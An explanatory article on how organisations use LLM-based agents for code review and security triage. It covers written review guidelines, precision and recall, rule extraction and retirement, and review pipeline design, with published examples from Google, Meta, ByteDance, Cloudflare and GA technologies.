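# Automated code review and security triage under written guidelines in organisations

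## What automated code review and security triage do in a software organisation

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed edit to a program, usually before it joins the team's shared code. Security triage means sorting possible security problems into those to act on, investigate or close, and giving each a priority. For decades people did both jobs, with some help from simple checking programs. Organisations now give a growing share of the work to systems built on large language models (LLMs), which read code and prose and write comments or decisions. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's own product, Copilot code review, now does more than one in five code reviews on its platform, and over 12,000 organisations run it on every proposed edit. Organisations steer these systems with guidelines, which are written instructions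 on what to report, what to ignore and how to rank what they report.

### The path of one change

Take an invented example. A developer at an online shop wants customers to be able to download their past orders. She edits two files on her own machine, and one of the new lines fetches the orders from the database:

`rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = " + customer_id)`

A developer uploads an edit, with a short description, to the platform where her company keeps its codebase. The proposed edit is called a change. GitHub calls it a pull request, GitLab calls it a merge request, and Meta calls it a diff, a word that elsewhere means the line-by-line comparison of new code with old.

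The upload starts continuous integration (CI), a set of programs that build the software with the change in it and run the tests. Linters, which look for style errors and common mistakes, usually run here too. So do static analysis scanners (SAST), which search source code for patterns of known vulnerabilities without running it. Each problem they report is called a finding and has a location, an explanation and usually a severity.

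After an author submits a change, a reviewer reads it. In Google's published account of its practice, reviewers post comments on the diff, the author uploads a new version in reply, and they repeat this until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". A review agent is a system built on a language model that works at the same point. It reads the change and its surroundings and returns findings or a verdict, which is an overall decision such as approve or block. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places two steps before the reading: deciding which changes need attention first, and collecting the background a reviewer needs, such as related issues and the history of the files. Some organisations formalise the first step by assigning each change a risk tier, which determines how much automated and human review it gets.

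Approving a code change often takes more than one decision. Google requires three approvals: another engineer confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone the company has qualified in the programming language checks that it follows the language's conventions. One person often gives all three, and an author who owns the code and has the language qualification needs only the first approval, from a colleague. Anyone who wants a machine to approve changes therefore has to specify which of these approvals it gives.

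After approval, the change merges into the main branch, the version of the code the company builds its product from. (Meta's engineers say that the change "lands".) An auto-merge is a merge on automated approval with no human reviewer. In an override, a person sets aside the automated verdict and the system records it. Deployment then puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged rollout, in which code goes first to a small part of the system (a canary release) and then to progressively larger parts, while engineers watch the logs and stand ready to roll back. A revert removes a merged change from the codebase. A production incident is a failure in the live system.

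### What review is for

Most code review comments in a Microsoft study concerned something other than defects, although finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at the company in 2012. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of them, and code improvement, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code, was the top reason for 39%. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 review comments by type and found that 165 (29%) concerned code improvements and 78 (14%) concerned defects. Most of those 78 pointed out small logic errors, and five concerned security.

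A count of comments measures frequency but is a poor measure of value, because one comment that stops a data leak is worth a great many about variable names. The sample also excluded discussions with fewer than two comments. But the interviews were consistent with the count. Reviewers said the hard part was understanding why the author had made the change, and 91% of the surveyed programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. They also thought finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and a reviewer who lacks that understanding comments on formatting instead.

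The other purposes of review concern the team as much as the code. Google lists six benefits, including consistency across the codebase, shared knowledge and a record of why the code looks as it does. It states that checking correctness is not the main benefit, and gives more weight to whether other engineers will understand the code years later. Teams also use review to agree on design, as when a code owner asks whether the team has the expertise to maintain the new code or whether a simpler approach would do. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports similar benefits. In its survey of engineers who write scientific software, 85% strongly agreed that review was important, most often because it improves quality and spreads knowledge. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cautions that a helpful comment can still lead to an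 incomplete repair, or to one that somebody later undoes.

People disagree about whether an agent can serve all these purposes. Monperrus (2026) claims in *The End of Code Review* that it can, and more cheaply than people. For knowledge transfer, he relies on explanations and summaries that the agent writes when a change merges. He grants that informal two-way conversation between colleagues would shrink, and suggests pair programming and mentoring in its place. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developer productivity, objects that an automated review of a diff transfers no knowledge and doesn't show newer engineers how experienced ones reason. Monperrus offers no new data, and DX bases this objection largely on what developers told it. The case for automation is easier to make for finding defects than for the other purposes, if only because defects can be counted.

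### Triage and its three settings

Code review starts when an author submits a change and waits for an answer, while security triage starts with a queue of reported problems, many of which may be mistaken, duplicated or trivial. Triage means deciding whether each report is true, how much it matters and who should deal with it. The automated system may then close the report or escalate it, which means handing it to a named person or team.

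Suppose the line about customer orders reaches production. It could come back to the security team in any of three ways.

- A scanner alert on code. The scanner matches the line to a known pattern and adds it to a list of findings from the rest of the codebase. The evidence is the code itself, and the main labour is separating the real problems from scanner false positives.
- An incoming vulnerability report. A researcher outside the company writes that he managed to download another customer's orders. The team has his account and perhaps a demonstration, and has to reproduce the problem before it can set a priority.
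- An alert from a running system. Monitoring software reports that one account has requested the orders of four thousand different customers within an hour. Here the evidence lies in logs, and an attack may be under way while the analyst reads them.

### A fixed rule and a written guideline on the same line

A deterministic check is a test that uses ordinary program logic and gives the same result every time on the same input. For the example line, a team could write a check that reports any call to `db.execute` whose argument joins text to a variable. Such a call can allow SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands where the customer number should be and the database runs them. The check will report the line on every run until the developer fixes it, usually by passing the number to the database separately from the text of the query.

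A guideline might read, "Report any query on customer records unless the code has already confirmed that the person making the request may see those records." The line that runs the query doesn't show whether the code has confirmed this, so the review agent has to find the functions that lead to it, look for a permission check, and judge whether that check confirms that this user may see this customer's records or only that somebody has logged in. If it only confirms a login, any customer can read another's orders by changing the customer number, and fixing SQL injection would not prevent this. A fixed rule that required a call to a function named, say, `check_owner` would flag permission checks with other names and accept a function of that name that checks nothing.

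Adams and colleagues describe a similar division at Meta, where fixed checks use metadata, file paths and thresholds, and cannot determine what a piece of code does. They report that Meta's LLM reviewer can clear a large but trivial clean-up that a threshold would flag, and can catch logic errors that fit no pattern.

LLM-based review can give different results each time it is run on the same code. *Checkstyle+* (2025) tested a tool that applies style guidelines using an LLM alongside a conventional rule-based checker. Because an LLM's output varies, the researchers ran the tool ten times on the same ten Java files. The model also kept adding unrequested style recommendations. The researchers could not suppress these entirely, so they kept them as warnings and measured the tool's stability with and without them. *SWR-Bench* (2025) ran a single model five times on the same material and found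 that only 27 correctly identified problems appeared in every run, which its researchers interpreted as a sign of significant randomness. These results contradict Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic".

Teams can combine deterministic checks with a review agent. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes an agent with deterministic steps at three points in its pipeline, added because results varied from run to run when the agent used tools freely.

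### From inspection meetings to agents

Formal code review goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan at IBM described a process of planned, line-by-line inspection by a group. It was slow, and lighter review through software tools gradually replaced it. Linters and scanners took over the checks that a fixed pattern could describe. Researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether a change would attract a comment, and later models that wrote the comments. Monperrus cites CodeReviewer, which was trained on a large collection of diffs paired with human comments. Current systems are agents, in which an LLM uses tools to open files and run searches or tests, reads the results, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. GitHub rebuilt Copilot code review as an agent and reports an initial 8.1% rise in positive feedback, which measures how users reacted rather than how many defects the agent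 found. Research has moved in the same direction. Of the datasets that Khan and colleagues found for the LLM era, nearly 60% test reviewing itself, while the number that test understanding of a change fell from 14 to one.

### Why organisations automate now

Organisations usually automate code review because of the volume of code. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, over one year, significant lines of code per human-landed change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer per month by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of that growth to agentic AI. If the two averages describe roughly the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code to review (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

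These figures are self-reported by the Meta team that built the company's system for merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer, and the team uses them to explain why it built the system. The paper withholds exact dates and gives no number for the fall in timely reviews.

A study from outside Meta also finds that review slows as AI speeds up coding, though the effect is smaller. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that with AI, developers produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, while the time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in completed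 software, which suggests that waiting for review absorbs much of the gain from faster coding.

A heavy review burden does not necessarily call for more automation. DX, whose data show the median pull request growing by 64%, calls a significant part of the burden self-inflicted because developers send changes that are too large and poorly explained, as they did before AI. Smaller changes would help both human and automated reviewers. Automated reviewers also cannot apply standards that nobody has written down. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery, and only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey and has an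 interest in the 45% figure, but the 14% figure is less favourable to automated review.

### The false alarm and the missed problem

An automated reviewer or triage system can go wrong in two ways. It can report a problem that is not there, which engineers call a false positive, or it can pass over one that is, a false negative. Two ratios measure how well it avoids them:

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are real: real findings reported ÷ all findings reported.
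- Recall is the share of real problems that get reported: real problems reported ÷ all real problems present.

Suppose a month's code changes contain 20 real problems. An agent reports 15 findings, of which 12 are real, so its precision is 12/15, or 80%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. The team then rewrites the guideline so that the agent reports anything doubtful. It now reports 40 findings, of which 16 are real. Recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 40%, and developers have to read 24 false alarms instead of three.

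GitHub favours precision in Copilot's code reviews, on the principle that silence is better than noise, and Copilot makes no comment in 29% of them. When it makes none, the author of the change cannot tell whether the code was clean or Copilot missed something.

The usefulness of a flag depends as much on how rare the problem is as on how good the system is. Meta has a model that scores each change by its likelihood of causing a production incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause an incident (its recall). They publish no incident rate, but if 10 in 10,000 changes caused an incident, the model would flag 1,000 changes, catch six of the ten and raise 994 false alarms, a precision of 0.6%. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the change to a human reviewer, but it would be intolerable if a flag blocked the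 merge. The four missed changes are the greater worry wherever unflagged changes can merge without anyone reading them.

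## Writing the guidelines that the reviewer applies

In the invented example above, a team cut its agent's precision from 80% to 40% by rewording a guideline. Wording has this much effect because a general-purpose model can detect common bugs and style problems but needs written guidelines for local rules, for instance that this shop's support staff are allowed to see every customer's orders. Most teams already have much of this information, scattered across style guides and old review comments.

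### Collecting the conventions

Google has formal style guides for 15 programming languages, along with primers, library documentation and newsletters. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, an early system that applied these documents unchanged. The team trained a model on about 800,000 examples from past reviews in which a human reviewer had linked to a best-practice document. Given a source file, the model returned a position in the code and a link to the document that applied there. Google released AutoCommenter to volunteers in July 2022 and to all its developers in October 2023.

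The documents were written for people, which caused problems. When 15 developers rated about 370 of AutoCommenter's comments, they found that some linked to a section with several guidelines or a full page of dense text, so a code author could not tell which guideline they had broken. Other comments were correct but trivial, such as one about a missing full stop. The team suppressed 17 links that gave authors nothing to act on, and the share of comments that developers had marked as useful rose from 54% to 66%. The team reached its target of 80% after suppressing five more links and rewriting the summaries of the most common ones by hand. A team with a good style guide should therefore expect to split it into single instructions before an agent can use it.

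Style guides also leave out much of what reviewers know. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance's engineers compiled the rules for their review system of the same name. They started with the company's static analysis rules that developers tended to accept, then sorted human review comments to find problems that those rules miss, such as duplicated code and unclear comments. The resulting list had 219 rules for five programming languages.

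GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company, has automated the extraction. Its system, Kleene, reviews a developer's change on her own machine before she opens a pull request. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, explain how it turns old review threads into rules. An LLM carries out every step except the last:

1. It screens the threads and discards those that are trivial, duplicated or too specific to reuse.
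2. It runs a reproduction test. The pipeline restores the code to the state the reviewer saw, hides the reviewer's comment and asks a model to review the change, up to three times. If the model makes the same point unaided, the pipeline drops the thread.
3. It drafts a rule from each remaining thread and merges drafts that make the same point.
4. It tries each draft on the original change and on an invented example. A draft that fails on the original becomes more specific, and one that fails on the invented example becomes more general.
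5. The pipeline writes the finished rule into the rules directory of one repository.

The company started with 3,579 threads. Of these, 961 passed screening, the model missed the reviewer's point in 627, and 544 rules went into use. Early records are incomplete, so these counts do not nest exactly. The reproduction test is sensible, since a rule that repeats what the model does anyway only takes up space. But Asada and colleagues had no matching set of rules produced without the test, so they can't say how much the test contributed.

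### What a fixed check can take over

Some of the collected conventions don't need a model. Three of AutoCommenter's developers, each with over ten years' experience building static analysis tools, reviewed the 50 practices it flagged most often. They judged 33 to be beyond traditional static analysis, so a conventional linter could have handled about a third. The three disagreed at first on about 15% of the practices, usually because a document was ambiguous or combined several guidelines. For example, a program can easily confirm that a function has a comment, but not that the comment is clear.

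Only some rules can be converted into checks automatically. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns corrections given to a coding agent into lasting rules, tested this on 31 correctly specified rules. The converter correctly produced no check for 19 of them, because they could not be judged from the events it could observe. It produced checks for 11 of the other 12, and eight of those checks passed all their validation cases.

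*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents obey a repository's rules, has a useful procedure for judging whether a check matches its rule. Each check has a precondition, which identifies the material the rule applies to, and a postcondition, which that material must meet. A human rater rejects the check if it requires something the rule does not, accepts something the rule forbids or ignores an exception. The benchmark also distinguishes exact checks from approximate ones. Counting characters determines whether a commit summary is too long, but searching for words that end in "-ed" only approximates a rule about the past tense. An approximate check may be worth running as a hint, but it is a poor reason to block a merge.

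### The parts of a guideline

Each of ByteDance's rules has an issue type, a severity, a description and examples of both good and bad code. A guideline for an agent also needs a trigger, which determines when the agent considers it, and exceptions. The online shop's guideline on customer records, written out in full, might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The change adds or edits a query on customer records, or a function that leads to one. |
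| Condition | Report it if nothing before the query confirms that this user may see this customer's records. A login check is not enough. |
| Exceptions | The support console, which checks staff permissions on entry. Nightly jobs that no customer can start. |
| Severity | Critical if a customer can reach the code, otherwise warning. |
| Examples | Report a call to `get_orders(customer_id)` that follows only a login check. Pass the same call after `check_owner(user, customer_id)`. |
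| Scope | Everything under `shop/` and `api/`. |
| Owner | The accounts team. |
| Retire when | The database itself enforces customer permissions. |

In Kleene, the agent that applies extracted rules at first sees only their triggers. It then opens only the rules whose triggers look relevant, so the rest of a rule has no effect unless its trigger is selected. If the shop's trigger mentioned only new queries, the agent could let through an edit to the function that calls the query without ever reading the rule's condition.

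The guidelines need to define severity, or the model will apply its own definition. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a scale based on consequences. A critical finding will cause an outage or is exploitable, a warning is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a suggestion is an improvement worth considering. Developers who disagree with a rating can then settle the disagreement by checking, for example, whether an attacker could use the flaw.

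### What not to report

Cloudflare's security prompt has a list of things to flag, such as injection vulnerabilities and hardcoded passwords, and a second list of things to leave alone:

- theoretical risks that depend on unlikely preconditions
- extra layers of defence where the main defence is adequate
- problems in unchanged code that the change does not affect
- advice to consider some other library.

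The company's engineers first gave a model a diff and a rough prompt, and got vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. They now say the real value of prompt engineering is in telling the model what not to do. Their system averages about 1.2 findings per review, and they attribute much of this to the exclusion lists. However, they publish no comparison with the lists removed, and their current reviewers differ from the first attempt in many other ways.

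Google's experience supports at least excluding unchanged code. Before releasing AutoCommenter, its developers ran it on past reviews and found that 80% of its comments would have been on unchanged lines, where programmers typically take no action. They removed these comments with an ordinary filter, which is more dependable than an instruction when a program can check the condition.

The other exclusions on Cloudflare's list require judgement, and each may reduce recall. An agent told to ignore "unlikely preconditions" has to estimate what an attacker is likely to manage, and if it underestimates the attacker, it posts no comment. If the shop's agent reasoned that customers rarely guess each other's numbers, it would drop the finding that the guideline was written to produce. Concrete exclusions, such as the support console in the table, make this mistake less likely.

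### Scope and conflicts

A reviewer should receive only the guidelines that concern the code under review. *OpenCodeReview* matches file paths against patterns and gives the agent reviewing each file only the rule for that file. When several rules match, a four-level order of precedence determines which one applies, with the built-in defaults at the bottom.

Levels settle a clash between a general default and a team's own rule. They don't help when two rules stand at the same level. Suppose one company-wide guideline requires every service to log failed requests in full, and another forbids customer data in logs. A change that logs a failed order cannot satisfy both, and the agent may enforce whichever it happens to weigh more heavily that day. Somebody has to write "the privacy rule wins" into one of them. Nor should the narrower rule always win, because a single repository could then switch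 off the company's security rules. (Guideline files that arrive inside an outsider's change are a security problem of their own.)

Conflicts of this kind can build up unnoticed. At Cloudflare, a team can put its own instructions in a repository and also have a shared template added to every agent's prompt, so a prompt can combine text written by different people. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) evaluates an automatic remedy, in which a single LLM call groups the instructions, merges duplicates and adds a note on precedence where two conflict. How much this helps depends on the model's capability. Because deciding which instruction takes precedence is a policy decision, the owners of the rules would do well to read the LLM's note. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), which describes agents that collect rules from human review, leaves the detection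 of contradictory rules to future work.

### How many rules an agent can follow

Models follow single instructions well but often fail to follow every instruction in a long list. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models met individual requirements 98.7% of the time on average, and calls adding as many requirements as possible an anti-pattern. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay following 10 to 160 rules about length, paragraphs and required or forbidden words. A program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, the rate was at or near zero for every model.

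That zero can occur even when a model follows most of the rules. If a model obeys each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will obey all 80 in only 1.7% of essays (0.95⁸⁰), although it breaks just four rules in a typical essay. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports this kind of multiplicative decline in 15 models and finds that performance stops being reliable at five or six simultaneous constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) finds a distinct drop above 15 constraints in nearly all models. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) made every rule equally hard by reducing the task to replacing one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, could follow about 37 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, and about half as many when every word needed replacing.

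These limits differ because the tasks and the pass marks differ, and none of the experiments involved reviewing code. An essay has to satisfy every rule at once, whereas most of a company's review rules are irrelevant to any given change, and the reviewer's harder job is to pick out the few that apply. *TellOnce* tested something closer to this by having a system select the relevant rules for 16 tasks from libraries of increasing size. As the library grew from 47 rules to 497, recall fell from 93.3% to 80.0% and precision from 84.8% to 70.2%, a substantial decline but much smaller than the collapse in the essay test.

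Teams have found several ways to keep the list short. Kleene opens only the rules whose triggers look relevant. Cloudflare gives each of its specialised reviewers a narrow prompt. *Filling the Gaps of AI Code Review in Enterprise* (Budinský, 2026), a student poster, describes a system in company use that splits an organisation's rules among eight agents, each of which sees only the rules for its own domain. Budinský says the eight agents outperform a single reviewer but gives no figures for a single reviewer. Over 436 pull requests, 41.8% of the system's comments led to code changes, compared with 51.2% for the commercial tool CodeRabbit and 80.1% for human reviewers.

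ByteDance and Google trained their rules into the model instead. ByteDance compared two versions of BitsAI-CR trained on equal amounts of data. Precision was 17% for the version trained on a random sample of human reviews and 57% for the version trained on examples built around the rule list. The test cases came from the same rule list, though, which favours the second version. Training also makes rules slow to change, and both companies had to add a switch that blocks a bad rule without retraining.

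The layout of the guidelines seems to matter less than their length. Eliav found no reliable advantage for Markdown over plain text, though one model, Gemini Flash, did much worse when 40 or more rules were written as prose or a table.

### Testing for reports and for silence

A new guideline needs test cases where the agent should report a problem and others where it should report nothing. The second kind is most informative when it differs from a case of the first kind in a single fact. For the shop, one case could contain code that fetches orders after checking only that the customer is logged in, and the other could add a check that the customer owns the orders. Another pair could place the same query, without the ownership check, in the public shop, where the agent should report it, and in the support console, where it should not.

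Kleene's extraction pipeline uses only the first kind of case. It confirms that the agent comments when it has the rule and the problem is present, but not that the agent does not comment otherwise. Asada and colleagues later tested this on five rules that each contain an exception. For each rule, they built two matched pairs of changes from real company code. One pair varied whether the trigger applied, and the other varied whether the exception applied. A model then reviewed all 20 changes three times: with no guidance, with the original review thread unedited, and with the extracted rule.

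| What the model received | Made the required report (10 cases) | Demanded a forbidden change, trigger absent (5 cases) | Demanded a forbidden change, exception applies (5 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original thread | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The model found problems nearly as well with the original thread as with the rule. The difference was 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 40, so chance could explain it. In both cases that the model missed with the thread, it had described the underlying problem but left out a required detail. In another case, the thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write the word "opportunity" in full, and from that alone the model objected to the parameter `bk`, which does not appear in the thread.

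The rule may be more useful than the thread when an exception applies. In the five such cases, the model's review called for a forbidden change four times with the thread and twice with the rule. The interval for this difference also includes zero, and the researchers built some of the cases from the rules' own text, which could favour the rules. Still, a reviewer commenting on one change has no reason to list the situations where the advice would be wrong, so a thread will probably lack the exceptions. A team with a searchable archive of review threads could reasonably start by giving the agent the threads, and write a rule if exceptions cause false alarms. However, the researchers gave the model the right thread each time, and a live system would have to find it.

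### What became of 464 extracted rules

Asada and colleagues also tracked Kleene's rules through 65 days of production use, from July to September 2026. Of the rules in place then, 464 had at least one chance to run, meaning somebody used Kleene's rule-based reviewer in the same repository. Review comments cited 259 of these rules (55.8%) as their basis. 195 rules (42.0%) produced a comment that Kleene did not withhold, and 94 (20.3%) produced one with a recorded code change.

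The first and largest loss was the 205 rules that no comment ever named. They had many opportunities to appear, with a median of 27 sessions, compared with 34 for the named rules. Kleene doesn't record which rules the agent opened, so the researchers cannot tell whether a situation covered by the rule never arose, the agent failed to select the rule, or it read the rule and correctly made no comment. If the comments had been spread at random across the rules in each repository, about 130 rules would still have gone unnamed.

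Kleene also suppressed 906 of its 1,799 comments that named a rule. Before reporting an issue, the agent must confirm that it could cause a fault or future technical debt, that it affects others who write the same pattern, and that the reasons for raising it would persuade the developer.

The number of comments that name a rule is an unreliable basis for deciding whether to keep it, because some of those comments request no change. The researchers read every comment that named any of 12 rules. They had picked 24 of these comments in advance, as a contrasting pair for each rule, and 45 of the other 79 requested no change. In 27 of those 45, the agent stated that the rule applied but requested nothing, because it was deferring the work or because the code already met the rule's aim. In one comment, for instance, the agent recognised duplicated logic but accepted it because the author had left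 a note and a link to an issue about it. The researchers chose the 12 rules because each had produced both displayed and suppressed comments, so the proportion of 45 in 79 can't be used as an estimate for the other rules.

The 12 rules had also drifted from what the human reviewers wrote. Of the 56 separate clauses that later comments relied on, only two appeared outright in the original threads. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no source for the other 16.

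A rule about array limits shows this drift. A reviewer had suggested setting maximum and minimum lengths for a list of identifiers, and attached a snippet with both settings. The extracted rule kept that instruction and added that, without an upper limit, "queries, loops and external calls that grow with the element count" use up resources and expose the system to denial-of-service attacks. Two months later, a developer added an error notification inside a loop over records. Kleene cited the rule and objected that "the notification added here creates exactly this per-element external call". The records show a code change in response.

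The reviewer had asked for two settings in an interface description, but the reason for the request became a second condition in the rule. The company now had a rule about network calls inside loops that no engineer had proposed. A count of fixes would include the resulting objection as a success, and the objection may have been a good one. An owner who compared the rule with its source thread could have split it in two, giving the part about loops its own trigger and exceptions, or deleted that part.

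The researchers tested whether weak rules could be weeded out before they went live, using features such as a rule's length, its number of triggers or whether it included an example. Keeping the top-ranked half in each repository retained 53.8% of the rules that later produced a displayed comment, while a random half would have retained 49.2%. That difference, too, could be chance. The results suggest treating every new rule as provisional, though they come from one company's experimental tool and were reported by the people who built it. Other systems may select rules better.

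### Retiring rules and keeping files current

Teams add rules far more readily than they remove them. GA technologies deleted one rule during the 65 days. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews research on the instruction files that developers keep for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and notes that the files keep growing because developers rarely remove old instructions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 of these files and found that developers had revised 67% of the Claude Code files over several commits, in short bursts. Only 14.8% of the files covered security.

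ByteDance has a working procedure for retiring rules. Alongside precision, Sun and colleagues track the Outdated Rate, which is the share of comments seen by developers that were followed by a change to a flagged line. They assess each rule over 14 days, against benchmarks of about 65% for precision and 25% for the Outdated Rate, and consider dropping a rule that is precise but ignored. In one case, BitsAI-CR flagged a bare "100" as a magic number, meaning an unexplained constant. The comment agreed with the Go language's coding standards, but the developer gave it a thumbs-down. For Go code, the Outdated Rate was around 15% for ten weeks and reached about 20% as the rule set grew. It then rose to 26.7% in the weeks after the team began removing weak rules. The Outdated Rate for human reviewers' comments at ByteDance is between 35% and 46%.

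The Outdated Rate is easy to collect but crude, since developers also modify flagged lines for unrelated reasons. Relying on it for security rules would be dangerous. The rate was 12% for comments about SQL injection and 32% for comments about spelling mistakes. A team that retired rules by this number alone would keep the spelling rule and drop the one that protects against the flaw in the shop's query. For rare and serious problems, it is better to retire a rule when a stated fact about the code is true, such as the shop's condition that "the database itself enforces customer permissions".

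Rules also go out of date when practices change. Soon after AutoCommenter reached its first 3,000 volunteers, they filed many complaints about a single practice for Python imports. Google had revised that practice in early 2022, but the model had learned from older reviews. The team filtered out the affected comments because retraining would have taken too long.

Instruction files go stale in the same way. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studies lines that name a path that has since moved, and compares how agents behave when the line is left stale, corrected or removed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study by Treude and Baltes that found outdated references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Their tool detects only names that no longer match anything, so it would miss a rule whose names are still valid but whose reason no longer applies.

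To address this problem, Cloudflare runs a separate reviewer that estimates how likely each change is to make the repository's AGENTS.md file wrong. It rates a new test framework, package manager or directory structure as high materiality and strongly recommends an update. Major dependency upgrades and new linting rules are medium, while bug fixes and ordinary features need no update. In Cloudflare's example, a team moves from the test framework Jest to Vitest but forgets to update the file, so its coding agents keep writing Jest tests. The reviewer also flags filler such as "write clean code", tool names without a command to run, and files of more than 200 lines. In one month it produced 6,878 findings, 18 of them critical, but Cloudflare doesn't report how many led to an update. Because a reviewer that reads only the latest change has nothing to prompt it to check a rule that went out of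 date years ago, someone has to be responsible for rereading the rules.

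## Building the review run from change to comment

A written guideline has no effect until a program gives it to a model together with the right code. That program also determines how many reviewers run, which findings reach the author, and what happens when the author uploads a corrected version. Cloudflare built its program around OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and has published the design, including its thresholds and timeouts. When an engineer opens a merge request, CI starts a coordinator agent, which launches up to seven specialist reviewers and turns their findings into one review.

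Other companies chose simpler or narrower designs. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlassian's tool, which uses a single prompt and then filters the comments. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer at Huawei that chooses among 38 specialised prompts. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues built the smallest of the four tools around inexpensive open models (*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, 2025).

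| System | What the model reads | Reviewers | Check on the findings | Parts tested by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Changed files, plus any source file it opens | Up to seven specialists | Coordinator agent | None |
| RovoDev (Atlassian) | Diff, pull request text, linked task description | One prompt | Two filters | Five parts of the prompt, both filters |
| iCodeReviewer (Huawei) | The program and related functions | Whichever of 38 security prompts fit the code | The model explains and ranks them | The security prompts and two techniques inside them |
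| Ericsson's tool | The method around the changed lines | One prompt | Summarising and ranking | None |

Cloudflare and Ericsson published no tests in which they removed one part of their design and measured what changed, so readers have only the builders' word for why the designs work.

### Leaving files out

Much of a diff may be text that no developer wrote. Adding one library can rewrite thousands of lines in a lock file, which records the exact version of every library a project uses. Cloudflare's pipeline removes lock files before passing the code to any agent, along with vendored dependencies (outside code copied into the repository), minified scripts and source maps. It also drops any file whose first few lines contain a marker of generated code. Database migrations are exempt because they change the structure of a live database, even though tools often mark them as generated.

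This filter saves tokens but can hide problems. One of Cloudflare's markers is `/* eslint-disable */`, a comment that switches off a JavaScript linter. Developers also put it at the top of files they wrote by hand, so the filter can hide those files too. A new entry in a lock file can bring in a compromised library, so a team that hides lock files from its agents needs a deterministic check on dependencies.

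### Assigning a risk tier

Cloudflare sorts merge requests into three tiers with ordinary program logic and no model:

| Tier | Which changes | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files | Coordinator on a cheaper model, one general reviewer |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files | Coordinator and three reviewers, including code quality and documentation |
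| Full | Everything larger, and any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as `auth/` | Coordinator and all specialists |

Some evidence supports giving large changes more effort. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,800 changes, each containing a bug that a person had found. Among the open-source changes, an increase of one standard deviation in the log of diff size was associated with 41% lower odds that an agent caught the bug.

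But the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. The invented shop's order download touches two files and perhaps 40 lines. If neither path looks security-related, Cloudflare's rules would put the change in the lite tier, and Cloudflare names the security specialist only for the full tier. The SQL injection would then go undetected unless the code quality reviewer happened to notice it. The shop could fix this by adding its customer-data directories to the list of sensitive paths, or by assigning the full tier to any change that contains a database call. Cloudflare publishes the cost of each tier but no data on the problems each one misses.

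### Gathering context

By default, a diff shows only three lines on either side of an edit, according to *LAURA* (2025). For the shop's change, those lines are enough to reveal the SQL injection, but probably not whether the calling code checks who owns the orders.

Ericsson's tool gives the model slightly more context. It parses the Java file, finds the method that encloses the changed lines and sends the whole method. Ramesh and colleagues say that this context improved the reviews, but they report no comparison with reviews produced without it. Their evidence on quality is also limited. Eight experienced developers judged reviews of ten methods and made six positive, eight neutral and ten negative remarks. Sending the enclosing method wouldn't settle the ownership question either if the check is in another file.

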